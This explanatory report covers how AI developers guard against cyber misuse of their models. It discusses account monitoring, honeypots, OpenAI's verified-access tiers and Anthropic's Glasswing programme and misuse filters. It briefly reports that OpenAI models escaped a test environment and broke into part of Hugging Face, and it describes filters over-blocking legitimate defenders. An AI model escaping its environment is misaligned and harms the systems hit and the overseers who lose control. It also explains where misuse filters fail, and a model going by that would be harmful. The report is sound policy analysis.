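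AI companies usually ban an account only after some harm is done, because a single dual-use request reveals little about intent. The activity looks more suspicious once the agent moves from one organisation to another or starts to copy customer records, but by then the attack is under way. In one case Anthropic described, an intruder went from a single stolen access code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, which is much less time than a company needs to investigate an account properly.

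Monitors have more time to stop a propaganda campaign than a hacking attack. Anthropic can sometimes stop a propaganda campaign while its operators are still preparing fake accounts and articles, before the public sees any of them. With hacking, much of the work the company can observe is already part of the attack.

Companies that act sooner must rely on weaker evidence. In an invented example, a company has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and its classifier catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging one innocent account in a thousand. The classifier would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so only around 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. A more sensitive classifier would catch attackers earlier but also flag more innocent customers.

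Those customers also lose some privacy. Somebody may have to read their work to clear them, and a coding agent's records can include a firm's unreleased software or a consultant's list of security flaws in a client's network. The company has to keep these records long enough to see a pattern, and a thief could steal them while it holds them. Keeping them for less time and strictly limiting who may read them would reduce the risk, but would also make slow campaigns harder to trace.

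Banning an account does not stop the person behind it from opening another. If the attacker is using stolen API keys, the AI company has to cancel them, which interrupts service for the customer who owns them. That customer is also a victim, and may learn of the theft only when its own software stops working.

### Sharing misuse data and setting decoys

When an attacker uses several models, each AI company sees only part of the attack. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), a group led by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that no single observer will then have enough data to detect it reliably. They propose an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool signs of misuse and coordinate their response. They also want a common format for alerts so that recipients can act quickly.

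With such an exchange, the researcher who watched the hacker attack online stores could have alerted both Anthropic and DeepSeek through one channel, though this would have helped only if both companies took part and acted on the alert. But if one company wrongly flagged a security tester, the tester could lose access to several services, and information given to one company would pass to others. An exchange would therefore need rules on what members may share and a way for users to appeal.

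Mittelsteadt and colleagues also recommend decoys, or honeypots, which are fake systems that look worth attacking but have no real use. For example, a hospital might set up an imitation records server containing invented patients. Staff have no reason to open it, so any visit is suspicious, and the hospital can study what the visitor does. The group wants governments and charitable funders to pay for research into decoys designed to attract AI agents, and suggests that organisations already running ordinary decoys start collecting data on agents now.

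Decoys have two advantages over monitoring by AI companies. They can detect an agent running on any model, including one on the attacker's own computer, and they collect very little information about innocent people. But a decoy detects only attackers who come across it, so it would probably work better against agents that try thousands of systems than against a spy who already knows which server he wants.

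Another proposal is to give legitimate agents a digital credential to present when they connect to critical infrastructure such as power or water systems, so that operators could track which agents had connected. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that this would need investment in technology to protect privacy, since a permanent credential could also let others track what an agent's owner does.

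### Whether ordinary controls still work

Several security experts think existing methods are largely sufficient. CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) quotes Matt Hartman, a former official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who recommends monitoring what agents do, limiting their permissions and looking for unusual behaviour. He accepts that these controls, like most security measures, reduce capability and speed somewhat. The experts were mainly responding to incidents in which AI companies' own agents had broken into outside systems, and to predictions that AI would take over the internet. Their argument therefore applies only indirectly to criminals, but the NCSC reached a similar conclusion from attacks on real organisations.

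The NCSC's conclusion is about what organisations could do, and many don't do it. David Chismon, who co-wrote the agency's November warning, has also said that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. There is some evidence that older defences are weakening. Anthropic described a Russian spying group that used AI to keep its malware from being detected by security products, which makes products that detect only known malware less useful.

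So far, attack agents seem easy to distinguish from legitimate software, although Mittelsteadt and colleagues predicted the opposite in May. Google found that current agents "trade stealth for velocity", and the NCSC also considers them easy to detect, though both expect or fear that this will change. Even when an attack is easy to detect, somebody has to respond to the alert. If a small company's only technician reads the alerts each morning, an intruder who needs three hours to take everything can finish overnight.

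## OpenAI's identity checks for security work

AI companies usually ban an attacker's account after the attack has begun. They can also check customers beforehand and give only some of them the abilities that attackers want most. OpenAI's policy on security work is based on such checks.

### Differential access

By June 2025 policy researchers were calling the underlying strategy differential access. A developer that follows it controls who can use a model's security skills, so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Refusing risky requests from everyone doesn't achieve this, because determined attackers can steal a model, build their own or use a slightly less capable open one.

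The strategy has three versions. Under Promote Access, a developer spreads a low-risk capability as widely as possible, for example by publishing the model or subsidising its use by defenders. Under Manage Access, which suits capabilities of medium or fairly high risk, the developer checks its customers and gives more access to those it trusts more. Deny by Default limits the most dangerous capabilities to a few chosen defenders under continuous monitoring. These include capabilities that would let a small gang attack as effectively as a government. Developers can combine the three.

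The choice depends partly on how capable the model is. AISI's scale runs from 0, for no security skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state, with human experts at 4. Developers should use the model's highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

Access also depends on the defender's maturity, meaning how well an organisation can use such a model and protect it from theft, and on how many other people rely on that organisation. The maker of an operating system rates highly on both and might get a powerful model with few safeguards. An independent researcher might get enough help to demonstrate a flaw, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. A small business would get the ordinary version.

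This works badly for water utilities, schools and clinics. Attackers often target them and the public depends on them, but few have the staff to run an advanced model safely. Developers can help them indirectly by favouring software suppliers, because a supplier's fix reaches every customer that installs the update.

### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 together with GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. OpenAI warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it was still adjusting them. Individuals could reduce the interference by verifying their identity, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

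In April OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and its August announcement gave no newer totals. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the expansion came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. At first, only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them, whereas Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview.

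OpenAI reorganised the programme in August under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised trial attacks and advanced research. With OpenAI's general models, separate software screens requests and can block them, and the model itself is trained to decline some of those that get through. At launch, Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading general model, but kept the model's own refusals. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to decline less.

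OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests on a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, first to Daybreak organisations and then to paying customers. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI kept its strongest security capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, initially for a few approved Red customers. Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers had used it to write working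 exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The total was more than five times the number researchers had reached with GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

### What each user can do, and what they must supply

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI had these rules:

| | Ordinary user | Verified individual (Blue) | Approved organisation (Red) |
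|---|---|---|---|
| Intended security work | Reviewing and patching code, planning for threats | Analysing malicious software, investigating incidents, checking patches | Authorised trial attacks, controlled research on vulnerabilities |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
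| Specialised Cyber models | No access | No access | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Organisations can also apply for Blue alone. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but by November individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red access as exceptions. Blue also no longer reduced refusals on the newest general models, except on some of them for users in organisations with Red approval. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals on GPT-6 Astra for all Blue users. For now, the programme has moved from Manage Access towards Deny by Default as the models have improved, as the theory recommends, but individuals have lost access relative to companies.

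An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The identity check involves a government ID, know-your-customer checks like those a bank makes, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI conducts the identity check through Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI may also ask about the applicant's security experience and intended work.

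Applicants also need a hardware security key, a device they plug into a computer or tap against a phone to log in. The ID check links the account to a real person, and the key then keeps other people out of it. OpenAI first announced a looser rule that would have required individuals using its most permissive models to replace their passwords, from 1 June, with a hardware key or another passkey, a login credential that a phone or computer can store. It then made the hardware key compulsory for all individual members from 1 September, and OpenAI's help pages now list a deadline of 1 October for existing members.

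An administrator must submit the organisation's application, which describes its security team, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. The organisation's owners then choose which employees or projects get access. The reduced safeguards stay off until someone switches them on, so approving a company doesn't automatically give every employee access to them. OpenAI has let organisations go without keys if they attest that their own login system resists phishing, meaning fake messages and websites that trick people into giving up passwords.

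GPT-6 Cyber has stricter conditions. The organisation must give OpenAI a list of the network addresses it will use, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests something risky. Some of these measures protect against the model itself. During the summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI software. Verifying users does not stop a model from attacking the wrong system on its own, so OpenAI trained the new model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

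At every level, users may test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the safeguards still block approved users from activities such as stealing passwords or deploying malicious software.

### Customers whose work OpenAI cannot see

OpenAI does not keep requests from some businesses under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, which a law firm or hospital might want in order to protect confidential files. This makes monitoring harder, because OpenAI cannot check a customer's past requests for suspicious patterns. In April, OpenAI said it might restrict its more permissive models for such customers. It now requires those who want GPT-6 Cyber to set up Private Safety Processing first.

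Similar limits apply to customers who reach OpenAI's models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about the user, the system they are working on and their purpose. For example, customers still need OpenAI's approval to use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. The Daybreak versions listed on Bedrock at the end of November used GPT-5.6 models, a generation behind the newest.

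OpenAI also forbids approved customers to resell their access or build it into a product for outsiders. If a verified security consultancy put a Daybreak model behind a chat window on its website, OpenAI would have checked the consultancy but not the people using the chat. There is a separate scheme for businesses that want to sell such services, and according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, organisations can get Daybreak capabilities through their security provider. This could suit a school that would not pass a review of its own security team, though the provider then has to know its customers.

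These limits are reasonable if monitoring is to catch what the identity check misses. But they most affect organisations with a duty of confidentiality, which often have the most to lose from a break-in.

### Which novices the check stops

This kind of check should stop most teenagers, since OpenAI turns down anyone whose documents show they are under 18. It should also discourage adults who would attack a website only if they could do so anonymously. Others may give up rather than buy a key, fill in a form and wait. RAND's researchers thought that chatbots had helped novices partly by keeping them motivated at the start, so a small obstacle at that point could matter more than its size suggests. OpenAI has not published how many applicants it rejects or how many drop out, so outsiders cannot measure how many people the check deters.

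The check is much weaker against an adult with a real name and no record. A hypothetical 26-year-old warehouse worker might say he is studying for a security qualification, and OpenAI could not tell from his passport whether he was lying. OpenAI also considers an applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen security in general. It might reject him on those grounds, but it would then also reject every honest beginner who gave the same answers.

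A novice who gained Blue access would get little more of the most advanced help than an ordinary user. At the rates OpenAI measured in August, 4 out of 200 advanced requests would be completed for a Blue user, compared with 3 for an ordinary user and 190 for a Red user. The novice could get Red access only by finding an organisation to apply on their behalf or if OpenAI made an exception.

But those figures probably understate what Blue offers a novice, because novices have mostly depended on flaws that are already public. In an example OpenAI gave in May, an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 could not get it to write a working demonstration of one published flaw, but a verified user could. This middle tier of access covered some of the preparation for an attack but not the final step, because the model still refused to try the demonstration on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would do that.

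Verification can also deter attacks by making the attacker easier to identify. Our warehouse worker has given his legal name to a company that monitors his requests, so if he breaks into something, investigators have a suspect. Knowing this, he may decide not to try. Verification won't deter someone who doesn't think he will be caught, or who lives where nobody will prosecute him.

An attacker might instead use somebody else's account. The hardware key protects well against a stranger who has stolen a password, but not if the owner lends out the account or works with the attacker. The case of the activist who used stolen access keys in 2026 shows why business accounts need their own protection. Under the GPT-6 Cyber rules, the list of approved network addresses should stop anyone from using a stolen access key from another address.

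OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after correcting what it called a technical issue in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. It did not say in its notice how many people lost access or whether any of them should have failed the check.

OpenAI's identity checks don't stop a novice who can get enough help without verification, including from other companies' models. The Claude models that solved all of RAND's challenges, for example, were on general sale. The checks can still limit access to more advanced abilities, such as finding hundreds of unknown flaws in Linux, and make OpenAI's own products less useful to attackers.

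### What legitimate users pay

Unverified defenders are subject to the ordinary safeguards. Half of the people given AI in RAND's trial had at least one request refused, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Blue and Red exist largely to solve that problem, but they also have drawbacks.

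One is delay. Suppose a town council's technician discovers an intruder on a Friday evening and the model refuses to analyse a suspicious file. If the council has not already been through the process, an administrator must apply and wait for OpenAI's review, and signing a contract does not guarantee approval. Organisations would be wise to apply before they need access, but the small ones that would benefit most are the least likely to have done so.

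The security rules can lock out honest people too. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* reports that two keys cost $68, less than half the usual retail price. A bank can easily afford that, but it is a bigger expense for a student or a volunteer in a poor country. Members also give up account recovery by email or text message. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the protection. The same restriction prevents an impostor from persuading staff to grant access.

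Applicants also give up some privacy, because they hand over a government ID and link their legal name to their research on software flaws. Some may have good reasons to do that research under a pseudonym. In late October OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including its safeguards against misuse, even if they had chosen not to share it. Members objected that OpenAI might train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. That addresses the complaint about competition, but OpenAI can still examine members' work.

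OpenAI can still block a verified user's request, or send it to a different model, if the request looks dangerous or is too ambiguous. The user can report a mistake to support in a description that leaves out anything confidential, but this may make it hard to show that the work was legitimate. People whom OpenAI rejects at the identity stage have even less recourse. Support staff cannot overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it, so rejected applicants may never learn whether the problem was a blurred photograph or something about them.

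Some people cannot apply, or have little reason to. A 17-year-old who wins hacking contests is too young. Someone without an ID that the system accepts presumably can't finish the check, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the hardware-key standard, reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. These restrictions may keep out some criminals and spies, but they also keep out people who defend hospitals in the same countries.

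Adult students and hobbyists can apply for Blue, and OpenAI lists security education among the activities it supports. But beginners have no employer or published work to cite when they apply. Independent researchers often have skill and a track record, yet they generally can't get Red without joining or founding an organisation. This is a loss because outside researchers find many of the flaws that software makers miss.

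### Is a verified identity enough?

OpenAI argues that broad access is safer than a short list of favoured companies. It expects attackers to get strong models somewhere, so it wants as many defenders as possible to have them first. It also says it is impractical and inappropriate for one company to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Matin told reporters in April. OpenAI wants clear, objective criteria to determine who gets access.

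The argument about numbers is persuasive because software has far more defenders than any company could select by hand, and a small supplier can matter as much to its customers as Microsoft does to everyone else. But OpenAI's practice is less open than the principle. Whether an applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" is a matter of judgement, and by November the company was choosing which Red organisations could use its best model.

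Verifying a user's identity does not prove their purpose, and OpenAI partly agrees. In May it said that broader access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. An identity check helps only with the first. For the rest, OpenAI relies on the applicant's promises, the description of the work and later monitoring. Asking users to prove that they control a website before testing it would address permission more directly, and companies already use such checks for other services. This would be harder for downloaded software, or for consultants who test other people's networks.

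In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026), a software developer who teaches in Paris, accepts that limited access is a practical response and gives large vendors a useful head start. O'Shei objects instead that those vendors' products depend on open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers can't afford compliance contracts. The maintainers will face the same automated discovery of flaws without the same tools, and the protection lasts only until equivalent models are widely available.

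Open-source maintainers can benefit from a restricted model without using it themselves. OpenAI told reporters that the owners of Linux and Firefox, which are both open-source, had patched all the vulnerabilities it found there with its new model. By April, a separate OpenAI scheme offering free security scans had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. But maintainers have to wait for OpenAI or one of its customers to take an interest in their project, and then find time to deal with the reports.

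In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. The training may be as valuable as the subsidy, since a water utility with free access still needs someone who can judge which of the model's findings to fix first.

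## Anthropic's limited releases and misuse filters

OpenAI gives verified customers more help with security work. Anthropic took a simpler approach in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, only to organisations it had selected. Two months later it began selling a model of the same class to everyone, with filters meant to stop people using it for attacks. In November it announced that those filters weren't yet good enough for its next models.

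### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, along with a programme for sharing it with defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of zero-days that the model had found in a few weeks, nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

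The maintainers of both programs had fixed these flaws before the announcement. For many flaws that were still unpatched, Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document containing the details. A hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the details in April.

Anthropic withheld the model because it had no safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output. It also expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to build equally capable models soon, and it wanted important software fixed first. Eleven outside partners joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage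 credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

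Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most one in a thousand of them.

### One model in two versions

In the June announcement, Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguard sufficient.

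The company had said that the hard part was making filters both strong and precise. To release Fable quickly, it accepted less precision. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set the filters cautiously, knowing they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and when they did, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable.

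Claude Mythos 5, released the same day to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, is the same model with some of those safeguards removed. In the models' first system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic (2026) described them as two configurations of one model. Anthropic kept this arrangement for later versions. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, it offers Fable to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply.

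The split lets Anthropic sell the model's general abilities to everyone and adjust the filter without retraining the model. But it also makes Anthropic rely far more on the filter. Nobody outside Glasswing could misuse Mythos Preview without stealing the model or someone's access to it. The public can already use Fable, so a failure of its filter would expose abilities that Anthropic meant to restrict.

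Handing a request to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, withholds Fable's extra ability but may still give novices the level of help that worried RAND. Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series, solved every challenge in RAND's retest. Any protection against novice attacks at that level has to come from Opus 4.8's own filters.

Anthropic also has models that it doesn't offer to outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August on an internal model that the company's staff used heavily for coding and generating data.

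### What the filters block

A misuse filter is typically another AI model that reads the user's request, the answer or both, and estimates how likely they are to belong to a forbidden category. If the estimate exceeds a threshold the company has chosen, the system blocks the exchange or passes it to a weaker model.

Anthropic lets anyone use its public models to review code, plan for threats, fix known problems, sort through security alerts and find vulnerabilities in their own source code. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns that the filters may interrupt other work, such as analysing malicious software or checking that an exploit works.

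With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic began allowing everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5 had been stricter, but Opus 5 already allowed this. The change is sensible because developers who find a flaw in their own program can often fix it without writing an exploit. But a volunteer maintainer who receives a report from a stranger may need to see the flaw demonstrated before spending a weekend on it, and the filter may block that demonstration.

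Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models says that Fable 5.1's filters produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5. Because the new model was better at attacks, the company kept a wider safety margin and expected to keep blocking some harmless work.

The filters also affect some work that has nothing to do with security. In a software blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that users complained in July that Fable had become less intelligent. An outside testing company found that the model was unchanged but that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own figures for the September models, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks using a computer's text commands. paddo attributes the gap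 to the security filters, even though the tasks involved no security work.

Programmers and attackers do many of the same things, such as reading unfamiliar code, running it and working out why it failed. In *AI #173*, the blogger thezvi argued in June that no filter could separate attack from defence as finely as people were demanding. He thought Anthropic would have to stop blocking similar requests altogether or remove much of Fable's ability to code to leave no way round the filters. The later reduction in false alarms suggests that the filters could still be improved, but the lost points on Terminal-Bench support his view that strict filters damage ordinary programming.

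### How professionals regain access

Security workers whose requests the filters block can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. In July it was a free scheme covering only the Opus and Sonnet models, as Anthropic described it then. Since 6 October it has also included Mythos, and it now has three levels:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Authorised trial attacks, developing exploits | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
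| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to have a paid plan and a government photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. The requirements are much stricter for the higher levels, where a small testing company without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, supply evidence of recent work for a client and employ two certified testers, which excludes consultants who work alone.

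The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have moved in opposite directions on access for individuals. OpenAI does not reduce refusals for individual members on its newest general models, while Anthropic lets individuals it has approved use the latest Mythos with looser filters. Anthropic reached that point six months after launching Glasswing.

Anthropic warns approved users that the filters may still block permitted work, and it prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion and destroying data on a large scale. Most members must also let the company keep records of their requests so it can look for misuse. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

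### How strict a filter can be

Filters on single requests have the same problem as the monitoring of whole accounts: attackers are so rare that most flags fall on innocent people. In an invented example, users send a million security requests, of which 100 are malicious. The filter catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Malicious requests flagged: 99% of 100 = 99
- Innocent requests flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
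- Share of flags that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = about 1%

So 99 out of every 100 flags are mistakes, even though the filter correctly classifies 99% of malicious requests and 99% of innocent ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of all requests that are malicious (here one in 10,000). For half of its flags to be correct while it catches as many attackers, the filter could wrongly flag only about one innocent request in 10,000, instead of one in 100.

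A published catch rate therefore doesn't measure how often a filter blocks honest users. For example, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of US export controls. When Fable 5 returned in July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new filter blocked the technique behind the controls in more than 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't include wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions doesn't show what security workers experience either, because it is an average over all customers, most of whom presumably never ask about security. With the invented filter, a professional who sends 50 requests a day would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful interruption each day.

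A filter that is usually wrong may still be worth having. Suppose that a looser setting catches 80 of the 100 malicious requests and wrongly flags about 500 innocent ones. The strict setting stops 19 more malicious requests but interrupts roughly 9,500 more innocent ones, or 500 for each additional malicious request stopped. If every interruption wastes ten minutes, innocent users lose about 83 hours for each of those 19 requests. That would be worthwhile if the request would have led to a hospital losing its records, but not if the attacker could have got the same answer from a search engine.

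How strict a filter can be depends on what happens after it flags someone. A company can't automatically ban or report people on evidence that is wrong 99 times out of 100, but it can give them a slightly worse answer. Anthropic's fallback to Opus 4.8 therefore makes more sense, because it allows a stricter filter than ending the conversation would. But Anthropic should tell users when this happens, or they will waste time wondering why the model has got worse.

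A filter also has several chances to catch an attack that takes several requests. If the looser filter caught only 60% of malicious requests, an attack needing five of them would get through about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes each check is independent, and a false story that gets past the filter once will probably get past it again.

Exempting approved professionals from the strict filter would make a larger share of its flags correct. If these professionals sent nine-tenths of the innocent requests, the filter would check only the remaining 99,990, along with the 100 malicious ones. It would wrongly flag about 1,000 requests, and 9% of its flags would be correct instead of 1%. This only works if few attackers get approval, so better identity checks allow a company to run stricter filters on everyone else.

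### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. The pause had already delayed some launches. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He said Anthropic had found that its filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

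Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay, and some headlines confused it with the release pause. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that this delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. The release pause will instead last until the filters are better.

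The pause follows from a tradeoff in misuse filters. As a model gets better at attacks, each malicious request that slips through can do more damage, so the developer has reason to lower the threshold for blocking requests. With the same filter, a lower threshold also blocks more innocent people. Only a better filter can catch more attackers without doing so, and building one takes time and staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

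The pause has no immediate effect on novice attackers, because it covers new models and the existing ones can already do everything that RAND tested. It could delay the next increase in what novices can do, but only if other companies don't release models that provide it first. Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Anthropic's customers can't use the delayed models, including for their own defence.

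Anthropic sets the standard its filters have to meet and decides when they have met it. It has given outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson, which should make it harder to declare the standard met too early. But the company set up this arrangement voluntarily, and it has a strong commercial reason to resume releases. Its share price rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect the delays to cost it much.

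### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 2 June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic. The company did not say how many had been fixed, which would be a much better measure of whether the head start had made anyone safer. It said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

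CyberScoop reported that customers had fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a different product, Claude Security, which scans code and suggests patches. At that time it ran on Opus 4.8, a model on general sale, so the repairs suggest that a public model can do a lot of useful defensive work and are not evidence for restricting Mythos.

Ten thousand flaws among 50 partners is an average of 200 each. At an assumed rate of ten repairs a week, a partner would need 20 weeks, and its customers would then have to install the patches. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which is a useful but not a long head start. Google found that attackers have begun to turn new patches into exploits automatically, so Glasswing's repairs also create some danger for organisations that are slow to install them.

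Even so, the head start probably did some good. The partners include the makers of the most widely used operating systems and browsers, and they could begin work before any version of the model was public. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without adequate filters, attackers would have been searching the same code at the same time.

### Who waits longest

Selecting partners whose failure could affect 100 million people puts small organisations last. A village clinic benefits when Microsoft or Apple fixes something it uses, but nobody in Glasswing is likely to examine the appointment system the clinic bought from a local company. That company could now apply for Defense Access, six months after the largest companies got access. Cost may also have been a barrier. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) a customer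 sends and $125 per million the model writes. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much.

Foreign defenders face additional obstacles. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. Anthropic decides who may join the verification programme partly by considering an applicant's legal environment and the risk that it could be forced to hand over its access. Anthropic and the US government together review every new application for the highest level. These precautions against spying are reasonable, but a power company can't change the country it operates in. If refused, it also remains dependent on foreign suppliers for protection against attackers who may face no such restriction.

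The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and volunteer maintainers could apply from the beginning for access through a separate open-source scheme. In August Anthropic added a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Developers can use the credits to find flaws and draft patches, but volunteers still need time to check the results.

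Limited releases also raise the question of whether a company should choose whom to protect first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Large organisations are better at lobbying than small ones. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Any sensible list would have included them because so much of the world runs on their software, but outsiders can't easily tell how much commercial ties influenced the less obvious choices.

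In April, only Anthropic had the model, and someone had to decide quickly which defenders would get access first. Those reasons are a weaker excuse for making the arrangement permanent. Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large projects of this kind. Such a body would still have to prioritize some defenders over others, but it could publish its criteria and would have no products to sell to applicants.

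## US government control over model releases in 2026

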